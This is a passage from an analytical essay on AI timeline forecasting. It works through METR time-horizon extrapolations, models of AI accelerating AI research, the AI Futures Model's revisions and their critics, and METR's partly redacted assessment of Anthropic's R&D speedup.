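To turn the trend into a date, a forecaster needs a starting point, a target and a rate. Suppose the best 80% horizon was 3.1 hours in March 2026 and the target is a working year of 2,000 hours. The target is 645 times the starting point, or about 9.3 doublings away. If each doubling takes four months, the trend reaches the target after 37 months, in spring 2029; if each takes seven months, it gets there after 65 months, in August 2031.

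Raising the target from one working year to three adds only 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the faster rate and eleven at the slower one. The longer target might be justified because a good employee may spend several years on a project or need several years to become good. Errors in the starting point also have little effect, since an error by a factor of 2.3, the largest that ErnestScribbler considered, moves the date by five months at the faster rate. If 50% reliability is enough, the extrapolation can start from 16 hours and reaches a working year in the summer of 2028.

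The rate matters much more, and so does whether it stays the same:

| Assumption | One working year | Three working years |
|---|---|---|
| A doubling every 89 days | June 2028 | November 2028 |
| A doubling every four months | April 2029 | November 2029 |
| A doubling every seven months | August 2031 | July 2032 |
| The first doubling takes four months, and each one after it takes 10% less time than the last | April 2028 | June 2028 |
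| The first doubling takes four months, and each one after it takes 10% more time than the last | December 2030 | April 2032 |

The last two rows start at the same speed and differ by only a tenth per doubling, which would be very hard to notice in a year of noisy data, but they end up more than two and a half years apart. In the shrinking case, the doublings get so short that infinitely many fit into 40 months, so the formula gives an infinite horizon in July 2029, which need not be taken literally. Supporters of such curves argue that at some point extra length stops adding difficulty, since a person who can run a two-year project can probably run a four-year one. They may also expect AI to speed up its own development, which would shorten the later doublings.

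METR prefers an exponential because it fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date. It also rejects an S-shaped curve that levels off, since the horizon has shown no sign of slowing and the early part of such a curve looks just like an exponential. The exponential is a reasonable description of the past, but it doesn't rule out a later levelling-off, because data from before a slowdown can hardly show when it will come.

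### Has progress accelerated?

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, tested the question on four measures:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score
- the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon
- an index that Epoch AI built from several mathematics tests
- an index built from WeirdML V2, a programming test that gives a system five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools

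A straight line on any of these means steady progress. On the second, it means the horizon itself is growing exponentially, because each equal step in the logarithm multiplies the horizon by the same factor.

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. The slowest-growing was a single straight line and the fastest-growing was a hyperbola. A curve with more adjustable parameters will nearly always fit old data better, so the researchers judged each curve by its predictions. They fitted it to the early releases only, measured its error over the following six months, then added one more release and repeated the process. They also checked whether dropping a single data point, or a block of them, would change which curve performed best.

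Three of the four measures showed strong evidence that progress had sped up rather than followed a single straight line from 2023 onward. Overall, two straight lines fit the data best, one for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, the WeirdML index, showed no acceleration. This may be because it rewards skills that companies have not concentrated on, or because it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which might be too little to reveal a change.

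The result is good evidence against still extrapolating at seven months per doubling, but much weaker evidence for a curve that keeps getting steeper. Two straight lines describe a single change of speed followed by steady progress, which corresponds to the constant four-month row in the table of dates. However, several continuously accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a growth rate. All three measures that sped up are also mostly about programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

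### What drives the trend, and what could slow it

For several years AI companies improved their models mainly by using more computing power. The computation used to train the largest models has grown three- or fourfold a year, which is similar to METR's original trend of 3.6 times a year. Researchers also found better algorithms, which get more out of each unit of computing power, and both kinds of progress depend on spending.

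The speed-up coincided with a different kind of training called reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. It works best when a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding. Over the same few months, companies began giving models much more computing power to use when answering. Epoch AI notes that these changes overlapped too closely to separate.

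The speed-up from reinforcement learning may have been a one-off gain. At first, reinforcement learning used a small share of the computing power in training, so a company could multiply it by ten without spending much more overall. Once it takes up a large share, it can only grow as fast as the total budget, and doublings might then go back to seven months. Some forecasters expected this slowdown to start in 2026 or 2027. Ryan Greenblatt (2025) reported an early hint in their favour in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, observing that big increases in reinforcement learning had brought no very large jumps. But he also put the doubling time for 2025 at about 135 days, down from 185 in 2024, and the figure reported in November 2026 was shorter still, at 3.6 months, or about 110 days. METR's figures did not yet show a slowdown by then.

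Physical limits probably allow training runs to keep growing for a few more years. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that by 2030 a company could carry out a training run about 10,000 times as large as the one that produced GPT-4. It found that power and the supply of advanced chips were the tightest constraints. Data was less of a constraint, provided that companies can also train on images, video and AI-generated text. A run of that size would require hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. The estimate is two years old and concerned what is possible, so investors could stop funding larger runs well before companies reach the physical limits.

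If computing power grows fourfold a year, a 10,000-fold increase over GPT-4 takes between six and seven years, until roughly 2030. After that, keeping up the pace would soon cost trillions. The doubling time therefore matters even more than the table of dates suggests. If it is four months, the trend reaches tasks that take a person a working year while computing power can still grow at this pace. If it is seven months, the trend reaches them in 2031, when the growth in computing power that produced it may already be slowing, and the real date would then be later. This gives some support to the view that AGI will come either fairly soon or a good deal later.

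### Whether the trend leads to a capable worker

METR's tasks are tidier than most work. They come with complete instructions and require no knowledge of a particular company, and a program checks whether they have been completed. METR has found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks parts of it. The human times come from people new to the project, so a task listed as eight hours might take much less time for someone who usually does that work. *How to game the METR plot* adds that few tasks fell in the range that mattered in 2025, and that their topics are public, so a company could train for them without meaning to.

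Tests on real work support the criticism. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finished 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that its staff gave them. Months earlier, Mythos Preview had reached a 50% success rate on METR's 16-hour tasks. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own office. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met its standard for employees.

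Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, converted models' ECI scores into METR-style 80% horizons and compared them with the horizons that OpenAI and Google report for work inside the companies. The converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

The conversion may overstate the difference. It gives the best models an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September 2026, but a horizon of 3.1 hours in March, doubling every four months, would have grown to only about 8 hours by then. Some of the jobs that employees hand over may also be impossible, as critics told Naam. If one in five jobs is impossible, no system can reach 80% at any length. Still, even a threefold exaggeration would leave the benchmark horizon about ten times as long as the horizon on real jobs.

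People who expect AGI soon reply that if AI's performance on real work lags behind the benchmark by a constant factor, the lag is only a delay. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which take 20 months at four months each and almost three years at seven. METR found that time horizons in several other fields differed widely in length but grew at similar exponential rates, as they would if the lag were constant. Those who expect AI to speed up AI research also care most about software, because that research is largely software work.

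But the delay is constant only if real-world horizons grow as fast as METR's. Naam argues that they do not, citing OpenAI's internal horizon, which grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. That evidence covers only four months, and the mix of jobs that staff delegate may have changed as they came to trust the agents with harder ones. Still, the growth rate on real work is the fact most worth measuring in this dispute. If it stays well below METR's, the dates in the table describe progress on a benchmark and are of little use for predicting effects on employment.

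Doubling the horizon also need not be the same improvement each time. Nguyen and Fithian re-analysed METR's results for 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were all about equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Gregory Lewis (2026) argues more broadly, in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, that no scale of AI ability has equal units, so whether progress looks exponential depends partly on what one chooses to plot.

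This is only a limited problem for forecasting, because one can predict when a trend will reach 2,000 hours even if equal increases along it represent different amounts of progress. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the growth is exponential. But the forecast does require human time to keep predicting difficulty in a similar way. Their data stop at about 30 hours, and they see no reason in principle why longer tasks should follow the same pattern. If difficulty levels off again beyond 30 hours, AI could move quickly from week-long tasks to year-long ones, but if it rises steeply, that progress could take a long time.

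Finally, there is no agreement on how long a time horizon AI would need to do a job. METR says that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate all jobs, even though most people work about eight hours a day. A target much shorter than a year could be reasonable, because most jobs consist of shorter tasks. METR counts a thousand one-hour problems as one-hour work repeated a thousand times, and a manager could similarly divide an AI's year of work into shorter tasks.

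But a job also involves deciding what to work on next, remembering what went wrong months ago and getting on with colleagues, and task length doesn't measure these abilities. A system could have a horizon of ten years on well-specified software tasks and still be poor at the rest of the job. If so, raising the target horizon from one year to three, or to thirty, would not make the forecast more reliable.

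## Models in which AI speeds up AI research

Dates based on METR's trend assume that progress will keep following the same pattern. If AI does a growing share of the research behind better AI, that pattern changes, and progress could be much faster than the trend. This is the third premise of the argument for short timelines, and informed people disagree about how far it has come true. *When AI Builds AI*, a report by Newman, Khan and colleagues on an expert workshop in July 2025, describes some observers who take the use of AI inside leading companies as a sign that fully automated research is coming, and others who see only better software tools. A model cannot settle this disagreement, but it can show how strong the feedback would have to be for progress to outpace the trend.

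### The feedback argument as an equation

Let A stand for the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much ability a company gets out of each unit of computing power, and L for the amount of research labour. A simple version of the argument supposes that

growth rate of A = *k* × L^λ × A^(−β)

where *k* is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) reflects how much extra researchers help. If λ were 1, twice as many researchers would make A grow twice as fast, and a lower value allows for people duplicating one another's work. The exponent β (beta) reflects how quickly good ideas become harder to find. With β at 0.5, the same team improves its software about 30% more slowly after each doubling of A.

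While people do the research, L grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does it, L rises with A, because more efficient software lets the same computers run more AI researchers, or better ones. If L is proportional to A, the growth rate varies as A^(λ−β), and each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. Progress therefore accelerates only if λ/β is above 1. Suppose that β is 0.5 and that the first doubling takes six months:

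| λ | λ/β | Length of each doubling compared with the last | First ten doublings | Next ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.93 | 45 months | 22 months |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 60 months | 60 months |
| 0.35 | 0.7 | 1.11 | 100 months | 283 months |

In the first row, each doubling takes so much less time than the one before that infinitely many fit into about 90 months. Nobody expects that, since physics must limit how efficient software can be, but the model could be roughly right for the first ten or twenty doublings. In the last row, AI has taken over the research to the same extent, and its software still becomes a thousand times as efficient in a little over eight years. Someone can therefore accept that AI will automate AI research without expecting an intelligence explosion.

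The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (December 2025) gives two estimates of how the doubling time changes for a slightly different quantity, the factor by which AI speeds up software research. Each doubling of that factor took about 0.7 times as long as the last in the model behind *AI 2027*, and a median of 1.2 times as long in the December model. These are ratios of times, so here a number below 1 means acceleration.

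In the simple equation, the speed-up factor is L^λ, and each doubling of it takes 2^(β/λ − 1) times as long as the one before. Doublings therefore get faster when λ/β is above 1 and slower when it is below 1. On that reading, the *AI 2027* model implied a λ/β of about 2, and the December model's median implies about 0.8. The uncertainty was wide, though. Doublings got faster in 38% of the December model's simulations, and in 17% they did so at least as sharply as in *AI 2027*. Both estimates also leave out any growth in computing power, which would speed up progress.

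### When experiments run short of computing power

AI researchers spend much of their time testing ideas by training models, and a million automated researchers would have to share the same chips. We can add this constraint to the equation by replacing labour, L, with L^a × C^(1−a), where C is the computing power for experiments. If a is one half, labour and computing power matter equally.

If C is held fixed, the runaway case in the first row of the table becomes one of slowing growth. The growth rate varies as A^(0.3−0.5), so each doubling of A takes about 1.15 times as long as the last. With these numbers, *a* would have to be above 0.83 for progress to accelerate. If C keeps growing, progress settles at a steady pace, with A doubling one and a half times for every doubling of C. A shortage of computing power would then replace explosive growth with growth limited by the supply of chips.

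Karthik Tadepalli's *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which making researchers seven times as fast speeds up overall AI progress by a factor of only about 1.6. Making them 1.3 times as fast speeds it up by a factor of 1.10 to 1.12. A given speedup in overall progress is therefore much harder to achieve than the same speedup in researchers' work.

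AI could also relieve the shortage of computing power. A researcher who chooses experiments well learns more from the same chips, so better judgement can partly substitute for more chips. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project also expects companies with vast amounts of AI labour to move towards research that needs fewer large experiments. There is no agreed estimate of the size of either effect, and different guesses about them account for much of the disagreement about how fast an intelligence explosion would be.

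METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, published in August 2025, reports a small survey that predates the latest evidence. Eight people with experience of AI research or AI forecasting and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would triple in speed before 2029, so that two years would bring as much progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024, counting both computing power and better methods. The median was 20% for the first group and 8% for the superforecasters. When told to assume that AI could beat human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, the superforecasters raised their median to 18%, while the first group's barely changed, at 20.5%. The sample is too small for the exact figures to mean much, but even the group with the higher estimates thought it quite possible that AI could do month-long research projects without progress tripling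 in speed.

### The AI Futures Model

The best-known attempt to combine all this is the AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project released in December 2025 and has revised several times. Its inputs are a leading company's human research staff and its computing power, which is divided between experiments and training. The model tracks "effective compute", which is training computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software. The AI Futures Project fitted some parameters to data and chose the rest by intuition, then ran many simulations, each with different values drawn from the ranges it considered plausible.

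A simulation passes through three stages:

1. *From today to the Automated Coder.* AI takes over more and more coding, which lets the company set up experiments faster. At the end of this stage, AI on its own would get as much coding done as all the company's programmers would without AI.
2. *From the Automated Coder to the SAR.* AI improves at "research taste", the ability to choose good directions, pick the right experiments and learn from the results. An SAR has as much of it as the company's best human researcher.
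3. *From the SAR onwards.* People no longer contribute to the research. The simulation passes TED-AI and may reach superintelligence, which the authors define as a lead over the best humans twice as large as the best humans' lead over the median professional.

Research taste determines whether progress in the third stage is explosive. Once AI does all the coding, getting better at coding helps less and less because the company is limited by its supply of chips. Better taste still helps because it makes each experiment more valuable. The modelers think that the best researchers get about four times as much from an experiment as median ones do. If AI's taste keeps improving faster than ideas get harder to find, progress accelerates even without new chips. With Lifland's parameters, the December model gave a 26% chance of going from Automated Coder to superintelligence within a year and a 43%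 chance within three years. In some simulations, the acceleration stopped and resumed only when the company acquired more computing power.

The August 2026 version gave somewhat lower odds of very fast explosions because, unlike the earlier version, it accounted for the fact that a new method has no effect until the company trains a new model with it. Brendan Halstead, who joined Kokotajlo and Lifland as a forecaster that month, took the earlier omission as a warning that there could be other delays nobody had thought of.

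#### Three ways to place the first milestone

The date of the Automated Coder depends on how much effective compute it needs, which nobody can measure directly. The original model started from a guess at the METR time horizon an Automated Coder would have, then estimated how much effective compute it would take to get there. People disagree widely about the required horizon and about whether doublings get easier as tasks get longer. In Kokotajlo's version of the model in December 2025, replacing an accelerating curve with a plain exponential moved the Automated Coder from 2029 to 2034.

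In August 2026 the AI Futures Project therefore added two alternatives, coding uplift and revenue. All three of its forecasters gave the most weight to uplift, which is how many times faster programmers work with AI. An uplift of 1 means AI doesn't help, so they expect uplift minus 1 to grow exponentially.

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 at present, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. The doubling time applies to the uplift minus 1, which must grow from 1 to 19. That takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in May 2028. The present uplift is very uncertain. Kokotajlo treated 1.04, from one of METR's studies, as roughly a lower bound, while a survey of Anthropic staff gave 4. With the other two estimates unchanged, starting from 1.04 would put the Automated Coder in spring 2030, and starting from 4 would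 put it in autumn 2027.

A weakness of this method is that uplift measures people and AI working together. AI could make every engineer twenty times as fast and still be useless without an engineer to direct it, in which case no company would choose the AI over its staff. The full model therefore simulates which coding tasks AI can take over completely, but that requires more guesses about how difficult the last few tasks are.

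The revenue method assumes that the leading company's revenue grows exponentially with the ECI, Epoch AI's combined benchmark score. So far revenue has risen tenfold for every 15 points, which is about a year's progress at the August rate. The forecasters then guess how much revenue a company would have when it first had an Automated Coder. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on prices and on how much computing power the company sets aside for customers. A company might also use its best coding system only internally.

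Lifland and colleagues were surprised that the three methods gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo became more confident as a result. The agreement is only modest evidence, because the same people chose the parameters for all three methods and admitted they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but Lifland had seen the output of the simple uplift model before setting his own uplift parameters.

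### How the forecasts have moved

Kokotajlo and Lifland add a personal adjustment to the model's output, so the dates below are their own views. In April 2025 they forecast AGI, by which they meant TED-AI. Lifland also forecast the "superhuman coder", a somewhat more demanding version of the Automated Coder.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
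| April 2025 | AGI in 2028 | AGI in 2031, superhuman coder in 2030 | |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder in 2030 | Automated Coder in mid-2032 | A new model in which early AI help matters less |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder in mid-2028 | Automated Coder in mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder in November 2027 | Automated Coder in January 2030 | Uplift and revenue as further evidence |
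| 10 November 2026 | SAR likely in 2027 | SAR likely in 2027 | METR's assessment of Anthropic |

Lifland said in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an August 2026 episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, that the dates in the *AI 2027* scenario were close to Kokotajlo's median when the group started writing. Kokotajlo's median then moved later, but shifting the whole story by a year or two would have required a lot of rewriting. *Introducing AI 2027*, published with the scenario, suggested reading it as roughly an "80th percentile fast scenario", one in which events move faster than in about four out of five plausible futures.

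The forecasts got later over the rest of 2025. As of January 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* puts Kokotajlo's median for AGI at December 2030 and Lifland's at January 2035, each two to four years later than before. Kokotajlo changed his forecast because he thought events were going somewhat slower than in the scenario. Lifland changed his, first because of corrections to the old model and then because of early results from the new one.

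With Lifland's parameters, the new model's central forecast for the arrival of the superhuman coder was December 2031, five years later than the old model's. Its developers attributed about two of those years to a smaller effect from AI's help with research before full automation. The old model had left out diminishing returns, so if AI doubled the speed of software research, the growth rate of efficiency doubled permanently, as though β were zero in the simple equation. Revised parameters, slower expected growth in staff and computing power, and the need for experiments accounted for about a year each. The developers said that such changes in modelling had shifted their views more than any new evidence about AI had.

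New evidence mattered more in April 2026, when the AI Futures Project switched to METR's revised data and added newly tested systems, including Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also reduced his estimate of the horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

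By August the three forecasters had similar views on how soon the Automated Coder might arrive, but very different views on how late it might be. Kokotajlo gave it a 10% chance of arriving by January 2027 and a 90% chance by April 2030. Halstead's dates for the same probabilities were January 2027 and January 2050, with a median of January 2029. Lifland's were June 2027 and October 2070. The medians alone don't show that Lifland still saw a 10% chance of waiting more than 44 years for AI that could replace a company's programmers.

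In August, the forecasters also clarified that all their dates now assumed development would go as fast as technically possible. Some of them had already been assuming this, but the model's documentation had implied that they allowed for government intervention and other delays. This change in assumptions could explain part of any difference between the August dates and earlier ones, although they do not list it as a reason for the shift.

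### The November update

METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues converted this into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI, which is about 2^0.8. They had published their August forecasts less than three months before, and even the most aggressive, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress that much by November.

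They responded with several quick forecasts of the SAR:

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027, depending on how it treats uncertainty |
| Extend the growth in the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per ECI point | December 2027, or July 2027 if all the speed-up came in the past year |
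| A simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027, if AI can drive an explosion through software alone |
| The AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold acceleration in November 2026 | Median February 2027 |

Most of the simple extrapolations leave out further speed-up from automation, so the dates they predict could be too late. The methods also share much of their evidence. They rely on METR's estimate, on reports from Anthropic's staff, or on the company's chart of automation, so a mistake about Anthropic could affect nearly all of them. The update acknowledges that staff may overstate how much AI helps them.

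The last row needs the most caution. Filtering discards the simulations that disagree with METR's estimate and looks at the outcomes of the rest. In the typical surviving simulation, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026, so it needed little further improvement. Filtering is a reasonable way to update a model if its structure is right and only its parameters are uncertain. But the model gave a result like METR's less than a 4% chance, which is also a reason to doubt its structure, and the surviving simulations come from the extreme edge of its range. Lifland and colleagues looked for the mistake but reached no firm conclusion.

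They also tried requiring an acceleration of 1.2 in May 2026 as well as 1.7 in November. This moved the forecasts later, because progress in those simulations was speeding up less steeply. The result also depends on METR's estimate of the overall acceleration, and METR would not have been surprised by any value between 1.3 and 3. At 1.3, the same conversion gives an AI-driven acceleration of only about 1.2.

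The forecasters based their prediction of an SAR in 2027 on these results. They also gave TED-AI a 35 to 65% chance of arriving before 2028, so they evidently expect it to follow the SAR within months. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, drew a similar conclusion from METR's assessment a few days earlier, calculating that superintelligence would arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds. Cotra called this a naive extrapolation.

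### Objections to the shape of the curve

The earliest detailed criticism was of the model published with *AI 2027*. In June 2025 the blogger titotal argued that little evidence supported the accelerating curve that largely determined the model's forecast. On this curve, each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the last, so the time until the horizon becomes infinite depends only on the length of the first doubling. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite in 45 months, whether AI starts out able to do 15-minute tasks or tasks of a few nanoseconds. A model with this property will predict superhuman coding within a few years almost regardless of how good AI is today.

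Titotal also showed that METR's data at the time, which had only 11 points, fitted very different curves about equally well. On one curve the horizon became infinite by 2030, and on another it reached a few months. Titotal was disputing the assumption that the data favour this particular kind of acceleration, so someone could agree and still expect AGI soon for other reasons.

*Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* concedes part of this, admitting important limitations and "a few outright errors". With Lifland's parameters, correcting the problems found by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, moved the median date for the superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029. But the response rejects most of the criticisms and argues that intuition combined with a model is better than intuition alone. That is fair as long as readers can tell how much of the result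 comes from the model and how much from intuition. The shift of more than two years after corrections shows that the forecast was much less precise than a date given to the month suggests.

More recent data have strengthened the objection in one respect. Naam compared the horizons in the original *AI 2027* scenario with companies' internal horizons and found that the scenario's were 111 times as long as OpenAI's and 114 times as long as Google's. The newer forecasts are less vulnerable to this because they have switched to coding uplift and no longer depend mainly on how long a task AI can finish.

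### Does mastering AI research lead to everything else?

Tadepalli's main objection is about the step from SAR to TED-AI. Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings, but argued on 22 November that they concern only the automation of AI research. The AI Futures Model treats TED-AI as a further milestone in the same progression. People with long timelines usually reject this assumption. They expect progress in other fields to depend on things that better AI research cannot supply, such as data about how those fields work. If they are right, METR's assessment gives them no reason to change their minds about AGI. Tadepalli finds such a bottleneck plausible but does not claim to have shown that it exists.

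The model's description calls its translation from research ability to general ability very rough. Kokotajlo replied in December 2025 that today's AI may lack important abilities, such as learning continually on the job or learning from as few examples as people need, but that faster research would soon produce them.

Faster AI research would help with obstacles that research can remove. Automated researchers might well invent a way for AI to learn a trade from a hundred examples instead of a million. But they could not finish a five-year clinical trial in a week, and professionals learn some of what they know by seeing how decisions turned out years later. The time from automated AI research to AGI then depends on how much of that knowledge an AI could work out from existing records. METR's pilot survey found the same disagreement in 2025. The AI specialists generally assumed that a threefold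 acceleration in AI progress would mean AGI, while the superforecasters were split.

Tadepalli also questions how much of Anthropic's acceleration came from AI. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computing power for experiments. In Greenblatt's model, if that computing power grew at twice its usual rate, overall progress would speed up by a factor of 1.24 even with no change in AI's help. This could explain part of a twofold acceleration, but would still leave a factor of about 1.6 for everything else. The objection is therefore strongest when combined with Tadepalli's doubts about the size of the reported uplift. Tadepalli adds that Google DeepMind has caught up with its rivals' public models, although its own results on research automation look less dramatic than METR's account of Anthropic. If AI's help with research were already decisive,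 one would expect the company with the most help to be pulling away from its rivals.

### Erdil's case for bottlenecks

Ege Erdil, whose median for full automation is 2040, doubts that all the necessary abilities will arrive at about the same time. The *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, a second-hand account of Erdil's earlier debate with Matthew Barnett, traces their disagreement to how they interpret AI's uneven progress. Erdil thought that agency, the ability to pursue goals independently in the world, could be a much harder problem than specialised skill. If so, AI's strong performance in mathematics would be weak evidence about when it could run a project.

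Kokotajlo agreed about what AI lacked but thought it would be easier to add. According to AXRP, his view in early 2024 was that AI was already very good at most things other than acting over long periods, so companies mainly had to train it to do that.

If Erdil is right, the abilities AI lacks limit how much its other abilities can achieve. Suppose a research project has ten stages that each take a week, and AI can do nine of them instantly while the tenth still takes a person a week. The project now goes ten times as fast, but making AI even better at the nine stages adds nothing. In the simple equation, L stops rising with A until AI can do the tenth stage, and the feedback loop stalls. Similarly, an economy can't be fully automated until AI can do the hardest tasks in every kind of work. Erdil rejects the assumption that AI's strengths can make up for its weaknesses.

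The main reply is that earlier bottlenecks have tended not to last. Kokotajlo describes the past decade as "one vaunted limitation after another being overcome". The growth of METR's time horizons is also some evidence of progress in agency, since tasks that take many hours require an AI to plan, notice mistakes and recover from them. However, a lack of agency would matter most in work messier than METR's tasks.

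The AI Futures Project's forecasters allow for delays that their model leaves out. In August, Halstead assumed a 25% chance of unknown bottlenecks that would make the step from Automated Coder to TED-AI take at least six months. In many simulations, Halstead also capped that step at ten, five or two years, reasoning that AI would speed up chip design and production. Both sides expect bottlenecks, but Halstead's would typically delay the last step by months, while Erdil's could add a decade or more.

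## Measurements from inside AI companies

The forecasts of automated AI researchers in 2027 depend on how much AI is speeding up AI research now, which outsiders cannot observe. AI companies have the data to estimate this speedup but publish only some of that data. In autumn 2026 Anthropic let METR look at much more of its data, and the result is the most direct evidence yet on the third premise of the argument for short timelines.

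### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR published its findings on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October. The team held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power used for training, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of the company's models, mostly for analysing data. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that the scores covered both released and unreleased models, but that METR did not have unrestricted access to the unreleased models or to Anthropic's systems.

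The main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's combined benchmark score. METR compared how fast the company's scores rose between March 2024 and October 2025 with how fast they have risen since:

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, compared with before | Months of earlier progress made in one year |
|---|---|---|
| Central estimate | 1.9 times | 23 |
| 95% interval around it | 1.5 to 2.8 times | 18 to 34 |
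| Range under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times | 13 to 35 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times | 17 |

The third row matters more than the second, because a confidence interval does not account for uncertainty about the method itself. A value of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration. METR therefore also relies on other evidence for its overall judgement that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. That judgement covers only well-specified tasks, a limit easily omitted from summaries such as AP (2026), which reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

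METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case some of the apparent acceleration isn't real. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, which would make the comparison between companies misleading.

A year is also a short time for telling a faster trend from a one-off jump. If a single new model brought an extra year's worth of progress at once, the company would make two years' progress that year and then return to its old rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that Anthropic's public models alone could fit this description, with the jump at Claude Mythos, but thinks that the scores of its unreleased models rule it out. Adding the latest of those scores raised the estimate to 1.9, from about 1.7 in one of Anthropic's system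 cards, the documents it publishes with new models. The best evidence against a one-off jump is therefore the hardest to check, because outsiders can't test the unreleased models.

METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but says this is substantially uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training computing power does not explain the acceleration, but thinks factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. The 80% is a guess about why progress is still fast, and AI may have contributed less to the original speed-up.

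### The redacted evidence

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the assessment, and METR could disclose that it had done so. METR reported that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. This reason is believable, since a good account of what makes AI research faster would also help a competitor, but the redactions leave readers with little means of checking the conclusions.

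The redactions cover the most disputed points. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the full version, writes that Anthropic redacted the reasons for crediting AI with most of the continuing acceleration. Mowshowitz reports that it also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but readers can't see which possible bottlenecks it considered. The finding gives those who agree with Ege Erdil that bottlenecks will be decisive a reason to reconsider, but they have to take it on trust.

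Mowshowitz reads METR as implying that the unpublished case is stronger than the public one. That may be true, but METR also warns that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

Anthropic's August risk report described AI's help with research as substantial but still short of doubling its speed. Benzinga (2026) noted at the time that the company had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate of the speedup just below two. Anthropic thought that figure was more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall speedup could plausibly be above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied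 a speedup of 1.97. The public wording may have been true, but readers could not tell from it how close to doubling the company thought the speedup was.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at this factor of two. Cotra describes the threshold as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, with AI as a plausible cause. In early November Anthropic wrote in a filing for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks METR's findings show that it already has. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

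### Why doubling the pace takes much faster researchers

If all of Anthropic's researchers worked twice as fast, its AI would not improve twice as fast. Cotra explains this in two steps.

The first step concerns training. Suppose the computing power used for training and software efficiency each normally triple in a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling the pace means fitting two years of growth into one, an 81-fold increase. If computing power for training still only triples, software has to become 27 times as efficient, which is three years of ordinary software progress.

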